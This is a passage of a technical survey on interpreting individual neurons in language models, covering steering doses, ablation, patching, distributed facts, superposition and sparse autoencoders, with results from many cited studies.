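The ceiling is the more predictable of the two. Liu took 24 random neurons from each of six models, predicted that each would make the text repetitive or scrambled at a dose of 1, and then increased the dose until this happened. The average collapse dose was between 1.37 and 1.65 in the five Qwen and Llama models, so the prediction was too low but of the right order of magnitude. A dose of 1.5 corresponds to a ceiling of about 0.83. Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini, added later, collapsed at 1.79 and 1.38.

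Individual neurons vary a good deal around these averages. In Qwen3-4B, the average collapse dose was 1.37, with a standard deviation of about a third of that. If the collapse doses follow a bell curve, roughly 39% of neurons would make the text incoherent at 1.25. The *Neuron Persona Library* found a similar share, with at least 38% of first attempts at 1.25 coming out incoherent, although it used Qwen3-8B and a different test of coherence.

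Gemma-3-4B was the exception, collapsing at a dose of only 0.31. Nearly all the length of its residual stream lies along one dimension, so Liu suggests that a fairly small push can overwhelm the dimensions the model uses for its computation. Phi's stream is also quite concentrated, but Phi is as robust as the others, so concentration seems to matter only when it is extreme.

For the trigger, the clearest evidence comes from harmless behaviours that a simple program can score:

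| Neuron | Model | Effect of the push | Trigger | Same trigger as a dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer 25, neuron 347 | Qwen3-4B | answers in Chinese instead of English | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| layer 19, neuron 13312 | Llama-3.1-8B | multiplies instead of adding | 0.3–0.4 | 0.31–0.44 |
| layer 8, neuron 3742 | Qwen3.5-2B | calls simple sums "mathematically impossible" | about 0.6 | about 0.75 |

The first two neurons have a ceiling of 0.84, a dose of about 1.55, so their windows are wide. Each works with only one sign of push. Pushing the language neuron switched the answer to Chinese on all 12 prompts, and still did so when the prompt demanded English. Pushing the arithmetic neuron made the model respond to "3+4=" with "3×4=12".

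Liu also pushed ten random neurons from each of these two layers, matched for coherence budget, at the same doses. None of them changed the language or the operation, and the model kept writing fluent English or correct sums. But ten is a small sample, and zero successes in ten is compatible with a true success rate as high as 28%.

The push needed to trigger a switch also depends on how much text the model writes. At an alignment of 0.20, the language switch took 96 tokens to appear in at least half the answers, while at 0.28 it appeared at the first token. An experimenter who stopped at 50 tokens would have overestimated the alignment needed. The switch to multiplication never appeared within the first six tokens at any of 13 doses, so a test of only the next token would have missed it.

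Once the answer had begun in Chinese, it usually stayed in Chinese after the push stopped, because the model was continuing the text already written. When Liu gave the unmodified model the beginning of a Chinese answer, it continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts.

Two other harmless behaviours yielded no such neuron. One was replying in JSON, a structured data format, instead of prose. None of 1,200 neurons caused this when pushed. A faster search of 57,344 neurons found many that promoted an opening brace, but the best of those tested produced valid JSON on only one prompt in four. The other behaviour was sorting a list in descending order when told to sort it in ascending order. The highest success rate was 17%, and it came entirely from two of the twelve lists, both of which began with their largest number. Many neurons had the same effect on those lists, so the output was due largely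 to the prompt.

These failures limit how far the account can be relied on, as does the difficulty of predicting triggers. Liu measured the triggers for language and arithmetic instead of predicting them, and predicted whole windows in advance only for 15 neurons that govern a different kind of behaviour. The forecast of whether control was possible was right for 11 of the 15, but always answering "yes" would have been right for 10. The predicted ceilings were more useful, with an average error of 0.14.

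The effect of a small push was also a poor guide to the effect of a large one. In a pool of 61 neurons, the arithmetic neuron ranked last by gradient. A search that kept only the most sensitive neurons, like the one Park and colleagues used for "buy" and "sell", would have discarded it. The dose-response curve has to be measured at the push sizes of interest, because it may be flat for small pushes.

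### States that no input produces

The push sizes that work best may create a combination of activations that no text would ever produce. The model's response to that combination may be weak evidence of how it normally handles the concept of volcanoes.

Geiger and colleagues put the objection in terms of causal abstraction, their theory of when a simple causal model matches the computation inside a network. They compare steering with patching, in which the experimenter replaces an activation with the value it took on another prompt. Suppose that some direction in the residual stream has the same value on every possible input. Patching along it can never change anything, because the replacement always equals the original, but steering along it may still change the answer greatly. Geiger and colleagues argue that this kind of control does not reveal how the network reasons, because the direction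 plays no part in distinguishing one input from another.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examined how often interventions push activations outside their natural range, and what harm this does. They tested three common methods, and all three moved activations away from those the model produces by itself. They call this divergence harmless when it does not affect later layers, and "pernicious" when it activates a hidden pathway that ordinary inputs do not. Such a pathway can produce the behaviour the experimenter predicted, so a wrong explanation appears to pass its test.

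The unused connections described earlier, which could put lava into a packing list, would be pathways of this kind. Raising this neuron would still make the model mention volcanoes, but that would not show that the model uses the neuron to do so.

Controls partly address this problem. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) measured how far its interventions on Gemma 3 moved the activations and compared that with the natural variation between inputs. It also intervened at the next token position, where the activations moved about as far but the model's stated confidence responded very differently, so the size of the disturbance couldn't explain the result. In an amplification experiment, random neurons can serve as the control. If equal doses to different neurons take the model equally far from its normal states, but only one makes the model write about volcanoes, then distance from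 normal can't by itself explain the effect. However, a hidden pathway might respond only to that neuron's write vector, and testing random neurons would not reveal it.

A more direct reply is to keep the push within the range of activations that the neuron reaches on ordinary text, but this greatly weakens the effect. Suppose again that the write vector has B = 200, and that the neuron's highest activation on ordinary text is 12. On a prompt where the neuron is inactive, the largest natural dose is 12/200 = 0.06, which gives an alignment of 0.06. The language neuron had no visible effect below about 0.18, three times as much. If other triggers are similar, a push this small would not visibly change the answer.

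The numbers in this example are invented, but small natural doses seem to be common. Liu selected neurons that were more active on some prompts than on others, yet most of them contributed so little that the stream remained nearly perpendicular to their write vectors. The exceptions, with starting alignments of 0.24 and 0.36, show that a neuron's natural activation can be large enough to produce a visible effect.

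For the rest, it helps to measure the word's probability instead of waiting for the word to appear. If the write vector raises the score of "volcano" by 0.02 for each unit of activation, an increase of 12 multiplies the odds by e^0.24, or about 1.27, compared with 3.3 for an increase of 60. The smaller increase would raise a probability of one in a million to about 1.27 in a million. Someone reading the packing lists wouldn't notice that change, but the model's output gives the probability directly. The experimenter can then check whether random neurons raise it by as much.

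Even if one neuron stays within its natural range, the whole state may not be natural. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a disc of radius r that contains all the natural states. The states (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on the edge of the disc. Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, at a distance of r√2 from the centre, although each coordinate is natural on its own. Similarly, an activation of 12 may be ordinary in a geology essay but never occur in a packing list, where the neurons that usually accompany it are inactive.

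Some methods try to keep the model's activations closer to their natural states. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares steering in a straight line with steering along the curved surface where the model's natural activations lie. Changing a single neuron can't follow this surface, because the neuron's write vector points in one fixed direction. Staying on the surface generally requires changing many coordinates together, so the experiment would no longer test one neuron.

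### One vector, four effects

Even a complete dose-response curve may not support a single name for a neuron, because a stronger push does not always produce more of the same concept. Hewitt (2026) showed this in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* by building a vector that is a counterexample.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents concepts as directions in its activations. It usually comes with the ideas that a vector's length along a direction represents the intensity of the concept, and that adding two vectors combines their concepts. Hewitt used gradient descent to train one steering vector for four different tasks at four different lengths. One task was to write responses with negative sentiment. At each length, the vector steered the model toward one task and not the other three, although its direction never changed.

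In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered the model toward a different task. Their sum steered the model toward a third task, unrelated to either.

The geometry of the control window suggests how this is possible. As the dose rises, the normalised stream turns from its original direction toward the added vector. If a later neuron's gate depends on both directions, the gate can be most open partway through this turn and then close again. Different doses can therefore activate different later neurons, which may promote different concepts.

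A name that fits a single neuron at one dose may not fit it at another. The reply for the library's smallpox neuron, for example, comes from a single dose somewhere between 0.5 and 1.25. At a dose of 0.3, the same neuron might promote something else, and at its natural activations something else again. If the dose was 1.25, the test can support a statement such as "At a dose of 1.25, this neuron makes Qwen3-8B claim to be a virus." Calling it "the smallpox neuron" requires the same concept to appear across a range of doses, preferably down to the neuron's activations on real text.

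The experiment with two vectors suggests that the effect of a push might also depend on the prompt, because a push adds its vector to whatever the prompt has already put into the residual stream. If the sum of two vectors can have an effect unrelated to either one, a neuron that promotes volcanoes in a packing list might promote something quite different in an apology to a neighbour.

One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are artificial, because gradient descent searched for a direction with four effects, whereas nobody designed a neuron's write vector to have unexpected effects. Hewitt replies that other steering vectors, such as averages of activations, are no more natural. Trained vectors also steer better and damage the text less. Anyone who thinks the distinction matters needs to define it and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples.

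That reply is fair for steering vectors in general but weaker for neurons. Write vectors are already in the model before an experimenter chooses a task, and training shaped them for activations that occur on real text. An optimiser that can adjust every number in a vector may find a direction that is extremely rare among write vectors. The experiment proves that such directions exist but doesn't measure how common they are. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may be truly linear.

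Tests on actual neurons give some evidence that a neuron keeps adding the same concept as the push grows. The neuron for emotional distance made the character guarded at 0.3, cold at 0.6 and effusive at −0.6. The language neuron kept producing Chinese from its trigger up to its ceiling. But researchers picked both neurons because their effects were clear. Shone and Dunlap sampled more widely and found that neurons add two unrelated concepts in about 1% of cases or fewer. However, they counted concepts that a neuron adds at the same time, so their result doesn't rule out a neuron that adds one concept with a small push and another with a large one.

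Hewitt-style neurons are therefore probably uncommon, but their frequency still needs to be measured. One could push a few hundred random neurons at half a dozen doses each and ask a judge, who doesn't know the neuron or the dose, to name the concept in each set of answers. The *Neuron Persona Library* is large, but it can't be used to estimate the frequency because it keeps only one reply for each neuron and sign.

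## Silencing or replacing a neuron: does the model normally rely on it?

Suppose that pushing one neuron puts lava into packing lists over a good range of doses, and that pushing random neurons does not. The neuron can then make the model write about volcanoes, but it may play no part when the model writes about them normally, such as when someone asks about Etna. Ablation tests whether the neuron is necessary in that case. The experimenter silences the neuron while the model answers the question about Etna and checks whether the answer changes.

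The two experiments can disagree simply because they change the model by different amounts. In the earlier example, amplification adds a vector 30% as long as the residual stream, but ablation removes one that is at most 6% as long. Its direct effect is to lower the score of "volcano" by at most 0.24, which would reduce a probability of 90% to about 88%.

### Reading the two tests together

| Amplification on a benign prompt | Ablation on a relevant prompt | Likeliest reading | Other explanations |
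|---|---|---|---|
| concept appears | concept disappears | the neuron promotes the concept, and the model relies on it | the ablation damaged the answer in general |
| concept appears | concept stays | the neuron can produce the concept, but the model can do without it | the model uses the neuron, but other components cover for its loss; or the push worked through a connection that is idle on ordinary text |
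| concept does not appear | concept disappears | the neuron supplies one of several parts that the model needs | the dose was wrong; or the neuron supplies something that many unrelated answers need |
| concept does not appear | concept stays | the neuron only detects the concept, or has nothing to do with it | the dose was wrong, and other components cover for the neuron |

Most of the experiments described so far ran only the first test, so they can't separate the first row from the second.

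One way to rule out general damage is to ablate other neurons and check whether the model makes a different kind of error. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had to explain what heat and age do to a rubber band. Setting the neurons most important for language to zero broke the model's grammar but left the physics correct, while zeroing those most important for physical reasoning made the physics wrong and left the grammar intact. General damage would not produce opposite errors. However, the example covers only one question, and each ablation zeroed 5% of the model's neurons rather than a single one.

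### What to put in the neuron's place

A neuron always has some activation, so silencing it means replacing that activation with another value. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) compares four choices for this value, each based on its own assumption.

| Intervention | New activation | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | an activation of 0 is the same as having no neuron there |
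| Mean ablation | the neuron's average over a separate set of prompts | the average is neutral about the concept |
| Resampling | the neuron's value on a different prompt | the other prompt lacks the concept but is otherwise comparable |
| Patching | the neuron's value on a source prompt chosen for the purpose | the two prompts differ only in what the experimenter wants to test |

The choice of replacement value can change the result. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 12 on questions about volcanoes and 0 on other questions, while a second has an activation of 2.5 on volcano questions and 2.4 on all others. Setting either to zero might ruin the answer. Replacing each activation with its value from a question about rivers changes the first neuron from 12 to 0, but the second only from 2.5 to 2.4. The model relies on the second neuron for every question, so the harm from zeroing it isn't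 evidence that the neuron has anything to do with volcanoes in particular.

Mean ablation would also expose the second neuron if the reference prompts are suitable. If half of them mentioned volcanoes, the first neuron's average would be 6, a value it never takes. Setting the neuron to 6 would leave half of its contribution in place.

Patching can do more than remove a neuron's contribution, because researchers can predict from the source prompt which answer should replace the original one. It can also mildly amplify a neuron, for example by copying its activation from an essay on volcanoes into a packing list. This amplification is limited to a value the neuron reaches on real text.

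### Backups and duplicates

Ablation can make a neuron look unimportant even when the model relies on it. One cause is that other parts of the model compensate for the loss. Yavuz mentions earlier work in which "backup" attention heads took over when researchers removed the primary ones, and work on the "Hydra effect", in which later layers made up for an ablated layer. Suppose a neuron adds 2.0 to the right answer's score, and later layers add an extra 1.5 when it is ablated. The score drops by only 0.5, and the experimenter concludes that the neuron hardly matters.

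Later layers may be compensating if the neuron's direct contribution to the answer's score, calculated with the logit lens, is much larger than the drop. This check is rough. A cleaner one is to ablate the neuron while holding all later components at their values from the normal run, so that they can't compensate.

The other cause is duplication. Two neurons may both be active on a question about volcanoes, each contributing enough to produce the answer alone. Amplifying either one while the model writes a packing list makes it mention volcanoes, but ablating either one on the question changes nothing, because the other still produces the answer. Only ablating both shows that the model relies on the pair. The neurons in Qwen3-8B that could each move the model between "buy" and "sell" may well be an example.

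Testing every pair of neurons to find a duplicate is impractical, because one layer of Qwen3-8B has 12,288 neurons, which makes about 75 million pairs. It's more sensible to start with neurons that are active on the same prompts and have similar write vectors.

Groups of neurons give some idea of how common such sharing is. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, test a group of neurons C in two ways. They ablate everything outside C and see how much of the behaviour survives, and then they ablate C itself and see how much is left. Both results go on the same scale:

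score = (m − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m measures the behaviour after the ablation, m_full is its value in the unmodified model, and m_none is its value when every neuron under study is ablated. A good group scores near 1 when all the other neurons under study are ablated and near 0 when only the group is ablated. The first result shows a kind of sufficiency and the second a kind of necessity, but both concern the neurons' normal activations on relevant prompts.

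The behaviour was subject-verb agreement, such as continuing "The athlete that the managers" with "like" instead of "likes". In Llama-3.1-8B, about 200 neurons came close to perfect scores on both tests. That is a small fraction of the model's 458,752 neurons, but it suggests that the choice between "like" and "likes" doesn't depend on a single neuron.

The value of m_none affects how to interpret the other scores. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B adds numbers with 95% accuracy, and with 86% accuracy when only 28 neurons in the MLP block of layer 18 keep their activations and the rest are set to zero. If the model also scored 86% with the whole block switched off (m_none), this result would be little evidence that the 28 neurons matter, since other layers might be doing the addition. The paper concludes that the 28 neurons explain most of the important computation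 in that block, though the set is probably missing some neurons for larger numbers.

### The "say a capital" neuron

Arora and colleagues also studied a single neuron on a two-step task. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. The first version of their paper appeared in January 2026 and a revised version in June.

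They traced which neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct contributed most to the answer, found 257, and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful automated descriptions. These fell into six clusters, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The researchers then scaled each cluster, replacing the activation a of every neuron in it with

a′ = α × a,

where α = 1 is the normal model, α = 0 is zero ablation and α = 2 doubles the activation. Scaling changed the model's top answer for every cluster except "state". With the "Texas" cluster suppressed, for instance, the model still named a state capital, but of another state.

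The strongest neuron in the "say a capital" cluster is L23/N8079 (layer 23, neuron 8079). Its description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals", so it is active just before the model names one. Across 50 questions about different cities, the researchers scaled only this neuron, from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25, and recorded the probabilities of the capital (e.g. Austin), the state (Texas) and the city in the question (Dallas). For most questions, scaling the neuron could make the state overtake the capital as the model's top answer.

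When the model answers "Texas", it has identified the state Dallas is in but not that state's capital. This is the error one would expect after weakening a neuron that turns states into capitals. The neuron has the same role for other states, so it does not hold the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas.

This experiment tests something different from adding a constant on benign prompts. Scaling barely changes an idle neuron, so it can't show whether L23/N8079 would introduce capitals into a packing list.

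One advantage of scaling on a relevant prompt is that the neuron's own activation sets the size of the change. With α between 0 and 1, the activation stays between idle and normal. Scaling also accounts for the activation's sign, which matters here because the description of L23/N8079 and the effect of the "John" neuron both apply to negative activations.

The experiment is good evidence that Llama relies on L23/N8079 to answer these questions, but it doesn't show what the neuron would do in a packing list. It might do very little there, because a neuron that helps turn a state into its capital may need a state as input. In that case, it would belong in the third row of the table, as necessary but not sufficient.

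The switch to "Texas" could reflect a general tendency to give the intermediate answer to two-step questions, which small models show even without any intervention. Yavuz gave 20 such questions to three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models knew nearly all the separate facts but combined them correctly only about half the time, and their typical mistake was to give the intermediate answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is larger, but if it has the same tendency, any disturbance that weakens "Austin" might make "Texas" the most likely answer. Scaling other strongly active neurons in layer 23 on the same questions would show how much of the effect is specific to L23/N8079.

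### How much of a group is necessary

Yavuz started from a demonstration in Cammarata's essay on clean neural networks. Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing a group of 18 neurons changed its answer to "Simba", with the probability of "Scar" at 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91. The demonstration has a proper control, but it does not show whether all 18 neurons were necessary or whether a different group would have had the same effect.

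To find out for groups of his own, Yavuz took 12 neurons at a time and tested all 4,096 possible subsets of each group. He measured the logit margin,

m = score of the correct answer − score of the alternative,

and reported its fall as a fraction of the original margin m₀. If a margin of 5 falls to −1, the fall is 6/5 = 1.2. Anything above 1 means that the model now prefers the alternative. All interventions acted at the last token of the prompt only.

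The first study used Qwen3-0.6B and ten two-option questions about capitals, with options such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting the 12 chosen neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did not change it. The effects of the chosen neurons added up almost perfectly, and zeroing the group had nearly as large an effect on ten new questions. These results meet the usual standards for a convincing group of neurons.

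Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, and the margin did not change. The activations were nearly the same on every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation of 0.12. As with the second imaginary neuron above, the model depends on these neurons, but there is no sign that they carry information about Paris.

The same doubt applies to L23/N8079, because turning it down to α = 0 is zero ablation. The replacement value should come from a question whose answer isn't a capital, such as "What state contains Dallas?", since a neuron for saying capitals ought to be about equally active on all capital questions. If the neuron has the role its name suggests, its activation should be much weaker on the Dallas question, and patching that value into the original question should make the model say "Texas".

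Yavuz's second study is close to this test. It used two-step questions in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. For "What is the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located?", the source prompt was just the first step, which country the tower is in. Patching 12 neurons with their values from the source prompt made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 question-model pairs. Patching 12 random neurons in the same way never had this effect.

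Patching raised the intermediate answer's score by a median of 4.1 and lowered the correct answer's by 3.7. Zeroing a separate group of neurons, chosen for their effect when zeroed, raised the intermediate answer's score less, by 2.7, and lowered the correct answer's more, by 5.4. So patching did more to promote the intermediate answer, as one would expect from copying activations that belong to it. But some of its effect came from disruption, since patching the same neurons with values from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the margin between the two answers, a median of 85% to 92% depending on the model.

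A small part of a group can be enough to change the answer. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed it had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. Across all 28 cases in which the full group changed the answer, the smallest subset that also did so ranged from one neuron to eight, and in eight cases it was a single neuron.

In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer. A researcher who found only one of them might have taken it for the whole mechanism. Separate subsets were much more common when the model was unsure. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, and in 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact difference needs a new test.

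Simple arithmetic makes the pattern plausible, though. If patching each of six neurons lowers the margin by 1 and the original margin is 2.5, patching any three changes the answer, so the six split into two separate groups that both work. If the margin is 3.5, it takes four, and any two groups of four must share at least two neurons. The neurons are the same in both cases, but some look harder to replace in the second. Anyone claiming that one neuron is uniquely responsible for an answer therefore needs to report the original margin too.

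The effects carried over well to rewordings of the same question, where the subsets kept nearly the same ranking (correlations of 0.97 to 0.98). On different two-step questions, patching the same neurons lowered the margin by only 9% to 18%, compared with 152% to 189% on their own question. Unlike the first study's group, these groups were specific to their subject.

The evidence comes from small models and at most 11 questions per model, with one random group per question. Neurons outside the chosen 12 might also have worked, so the true number of alternatives may be higher, but not lower.

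### From knowledge neurons to distributed facts

In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed that particular "knowledge neurons" express particular facts. They worked with BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, and looked for neurons that mattered across several wordings of the same fact. Setting these neurons to zero made the right answer less probable, and doubling their activations made it more probable. In 2024, Niu and colleagues called the idea an oversimplification at best. They found that the same kind of editing could also change grammatical choices, and argued that the MLP weights store patterns in text that don't amount to knowledge.

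More recent work supports the view that facts are spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually gets a fact wrong only after many neurons are switched off. The neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, and the model recalls it through several interpretable paths. For example, the fact that Etna is a volcano in Sicily might involve neurons for eruptions, Italy and islands, but no single neuron for the whole fact. Amplifying the eruption neuron could then make the model mention volcanoes in a packing list, while ablating it would leave the answer about Etna intact. This result, shown in the second row of the table, should be common if facts are generally spread out in this way.

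Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, report what looks like an exception. They searched seven models for neurons tied to one person or place, which they call entity cells. For each of 200 well-known names they wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", recorded how far each neuron's activation at the name rose above or fell below its usual level, and ranked the neurons by

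(average deviation)² / spread of the deviation across prompts.

A neuron ranks highly for a name if it responds strongly and about equally to every prompt with that name. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the top neurons were in the first six layers. The Obama neuron, number 10941 in layer 2, was the top neuron for most spellings and phrasings of his name.

To test whether the neuron was necessary, the researchers multiplied its activation by a negative number, α. At α = −3, a normalised score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a similarly selective effect.

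Setting α = −3 is a stronger intervention than ablation. Zeroing a neuron with activation a and write vector w removes a × w from the residual stream, whereas α = −3 removes 4 × a × w and so pushes the model away from whatever the neuron writes. A model that works without the neuron might still fail under that push. The selectivity is impressive, since the model still recalled facts about Trump, but the result at −3 is closer to a reversed amplification than to evidence that the model needs the neuron.

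The sufficiency test is better. The researchers replaced the name with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the residual stream at X to an average over many entities. They then set one neuron to the activation it has for the missing person, and counted a success if the first token of a right answer was among the model's five most probable next tokens. This worked on 63.3% of 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the name, compared with 1.8% using the average alone and 1.8% using a neuron tied to a different person. Using another person's neuron is a stricter control than using a random one, because that neuron is also tied to an entity. Adding more neurons helped with only one more entity out of 79.

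The 63.3% is somewhat inflated, because the questions covered only entities whose neurons had passed the first test, and the researchers tuned the strength for each entity. The prompts also helped, since they already asked about a person and lacked only the identity. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other six models.

Yona and colleagues may be right, and so may Shone and Dunlap. An early neuron that identifies who the question is about can affect everything that later layers retrieve, even if many later neurons supply the marriage, the birthplace and the job. The Obama neuron would then be a point of access to facts stored elsewhere, as Yona and colleagues describe it.

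### Adding and removing the same thing

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, August 2026), a study of output language, is a good example of how to run both tests together, although it works on directions in the residual stream instead of single neurons. At each layer, Srivastav found the direction d that best separated sentences in two languages, then either added a multiple of d or removed the component along it. The study used random vectors of the same length as controls for the additions, and a measure of repetition to detect broken text.

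Adding the direction at layer 18 of Qwen3.5-2B was clearly sufficient to switch answers into or out of Chinese. The share of Chinese characters in answers to English prompts reached 0.994, compared with 0.027 for a random vector. In the reverse test, the share in answers to Chinese prompts fell to 0.001, compared with 0.866 for a random vector and 0.890 with no intervention.

Removal used the formula

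h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d) d,

where h is the residual stream and μ its average over the calibration sentences in both languages. This sets the component along d to its average, so it is a mean ablation of a direction, leaving the model about halfway between Chinese and English on that axis. In the early and middle layers it had no effect, and the share of Chinese stayed at 0.890. At the last layer it fell to 0.176, and the model mostly wrote English.

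In the middle layers, pushing toward English worked, but removing the language component did not. This is another example of the table's second row. Later layers could presumably recover the language from other dimensions or from earlier tokens, whereas no layers remain to do this after the last one. Srivastav also found that removal was less complete for Spanish and concluded that the model encodes language with partial redundancy. The last-layer results call for some caution because additions there tended to produce repetitive text.

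The same design would suit a volcano neuron. After ablating the neuron, the experimenter could also remove the direction of its write vector from the residual stream, which erases what every earlier component has written along that direction. If the model still answers the question about Etna correctly after the ablation but not after the removal, duplicates elsewhere in the model are probably writing along the same direction. If it answers correctly after both, it has another way of representing volcanoes, even if activating the neuron readily makes it add them to a packing list. The removal needs a control, such as removing the write direction of another neuron that is equally active on the question.

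## One neuron, groups of neurons and learned directions

Amplifying a neuron only adds a fixed vector, c w, to the residual stream. So even if a volcano neuron passes every test so far, those results don't show that the model stores its concept of volcanoes in that neuron.

### What a fixed vector says about location

A positive result is evidence about the write vector and the layers that read it, not about when the neuron is active. It also doesn't show how many other components write along w, because later layers receive only the sum of everything written so far. They respond the same way whether c w came from the neuron, attention, a group of other neurons or the experimenter.

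A successful push also leaves it uncertain which layer handles the concept. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. If the write vector of a neuron in layer 10 still brings up lava when added at layer 20, the successful push at layer 10 is poor evidence that the model handles volcanoes there. An experimenter can easily check this by adding the same vector at several layers.

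Different combinations of neurons can also produce the same vector. In the small Qwen model, each layer has 4,864 neurons that write into a stream of 896 numbers. If their write vectors span the stream, combinations of neurons can produce any vector, and there are 4,864 − 896 = 3,968 independent ways to change the activations without changing the block's output. So c w can come from raising one neuron, or from infinitely many combinations that leave that neuron unchanged. Most of those combinations would never occur on real text, but an experiment that measures only the vector's effect can't rule them out.

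Statisticians call this an identifiability problem, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind could not settle the question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that this problem helps explain why interpretability research is prone to false discoveries. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that predicted emotion. Interpretability methods, including causal ones, can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

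An untrained network can't write a packing list, so the lava itself is not an artefact of this kind, but the explanation of it might be. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing an explanation against a specific alternative. Here, the alternative could be that twenty neurons write along w and the experimenter happened to push one of them.

### Four claims about a neuron and a concept

"The volcano concept is in this neuron" can mean at least four things, and each needs more evidence than the one above it.

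| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The neuron can induce the concept | Pushing it brings up the concept on benign prompts while the text stays coherent, and pushing random neurons does not |
| The neuron normally contributes to the concept | Ablating or patching it on relevant prompts weakens the concept, and doing the same to equally active neurons does not |
| The neuron is specific to the concept | Its weak activations fit the concept as well as its strong ones, removing it leaves unrelated answers intact, and pushes of different sizes induce nothing else |
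| The concept is located there alone | Removing the neuron removes the concept from every kind of prompt, and no other neuron or group can supply it |

The claims don't form a strict ladder, since the "say a capital" neuron may contribute to a concept that it can't induce alone.

The lower two rows are hard to establish because they are claims about everything the neuron does and everything other neurons do. If someone checks 300 randomly sampled activations of the volcano neuron and all of them concern volcanoes, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as 1%. Testing one dose is also not enough, because effects can change with dose. Hewitt built a vector that has four unrelated effects at four lengths. Finding another neuron that also produces the concept would refute sole location, but confirming it in Qwen3-8B would require testing 442,367 other neurons and then groups of neurons.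 Researchers have good evidence that some neurons can induce a concept, but I know of no language-model concept for which anybody has shown sole location.

### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Until recently, most interpretability researchers would have expected the specificity claim to fail for nearly every neuron. Many neurons appear to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. The best-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

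The usual explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A toy network with two neurons shows how this could work for three concepts:

- volcanoes: (1, 0)
- tax law: (−0.5, 0.87)
- poetry: (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a concept, the network takes the dot product of its direction with the two activations and replaces negative results with zero. If the text is about volcanoes, the activations are (1, 0) and the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the final readings are 1, 0 and 0. If the text is about both volcanoes and tax law, each of the two concepts reads 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme works well when concepts are rare enough that two seldom occur at once.

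Amplifying a neuron can produce only one concept even when the neuron isn't specific to that concept. Here, raising the first neuron by 1 produces a reading only for volcanoes, although the network uses that neuron for all three concepts. Lowering it produces readings for both tax law and poetry.

A network can have polysemantic neurons and distributed concepts without using superposition. Superposition among neurons implies that they are polysemantic, but the reverse does not hold, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. For example, two neurons could represent only two concepts, in the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts because neither direction lines up with a single neuron, but the directions are orthogonal and there are as many neurons as concepts.

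Anthropic's *Distributed Representations* similarly distinguishes composition from superposition. In a compositional code, several neurons together represent a concept, each standing for a meaningful part of it. An eruption in Iceland might activate one neuron for eruptions and another for Iceland. Increasing the activation of either neuron would make the model produce a recognisable part of the concept, whereas doing the same to a neuron in superposition could produce a mixture of concepts.

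### Learned features as the alternative

If concepts lie along overlapping directions, one way forward is to ignore the neurons and learn the directions. A sparse autoencoder does this with a second network. It takes a vector x from the model and computes a long list of features,

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + b′),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W, b and b′ are learned. It then tries to rebuild the original vector as

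x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features. Each feature has a direction dᵢ, which acts as a write vector. Earlier work had applied the method to small models. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) showed that it could also extract interpretable features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model.

Amplifying a feature means adding a multiple of dᵢ to the model's internal state. This is the same operation as amplifying a neuron, so a successful result is equally weak evidence about location. Features also have problems that neurons don't, because they belong to the second network. Arora and colleagues note that the reconstruction leaves an error that nobody can interpret, and that features are subject to splitting and absorption. Splitting means that one feature becomes several in a larger autoencoder. Absorption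 means that a general feature fails to activate on some relevant inputs because a more specific feature activates instead, so a "volcano" feature might miss Etna.

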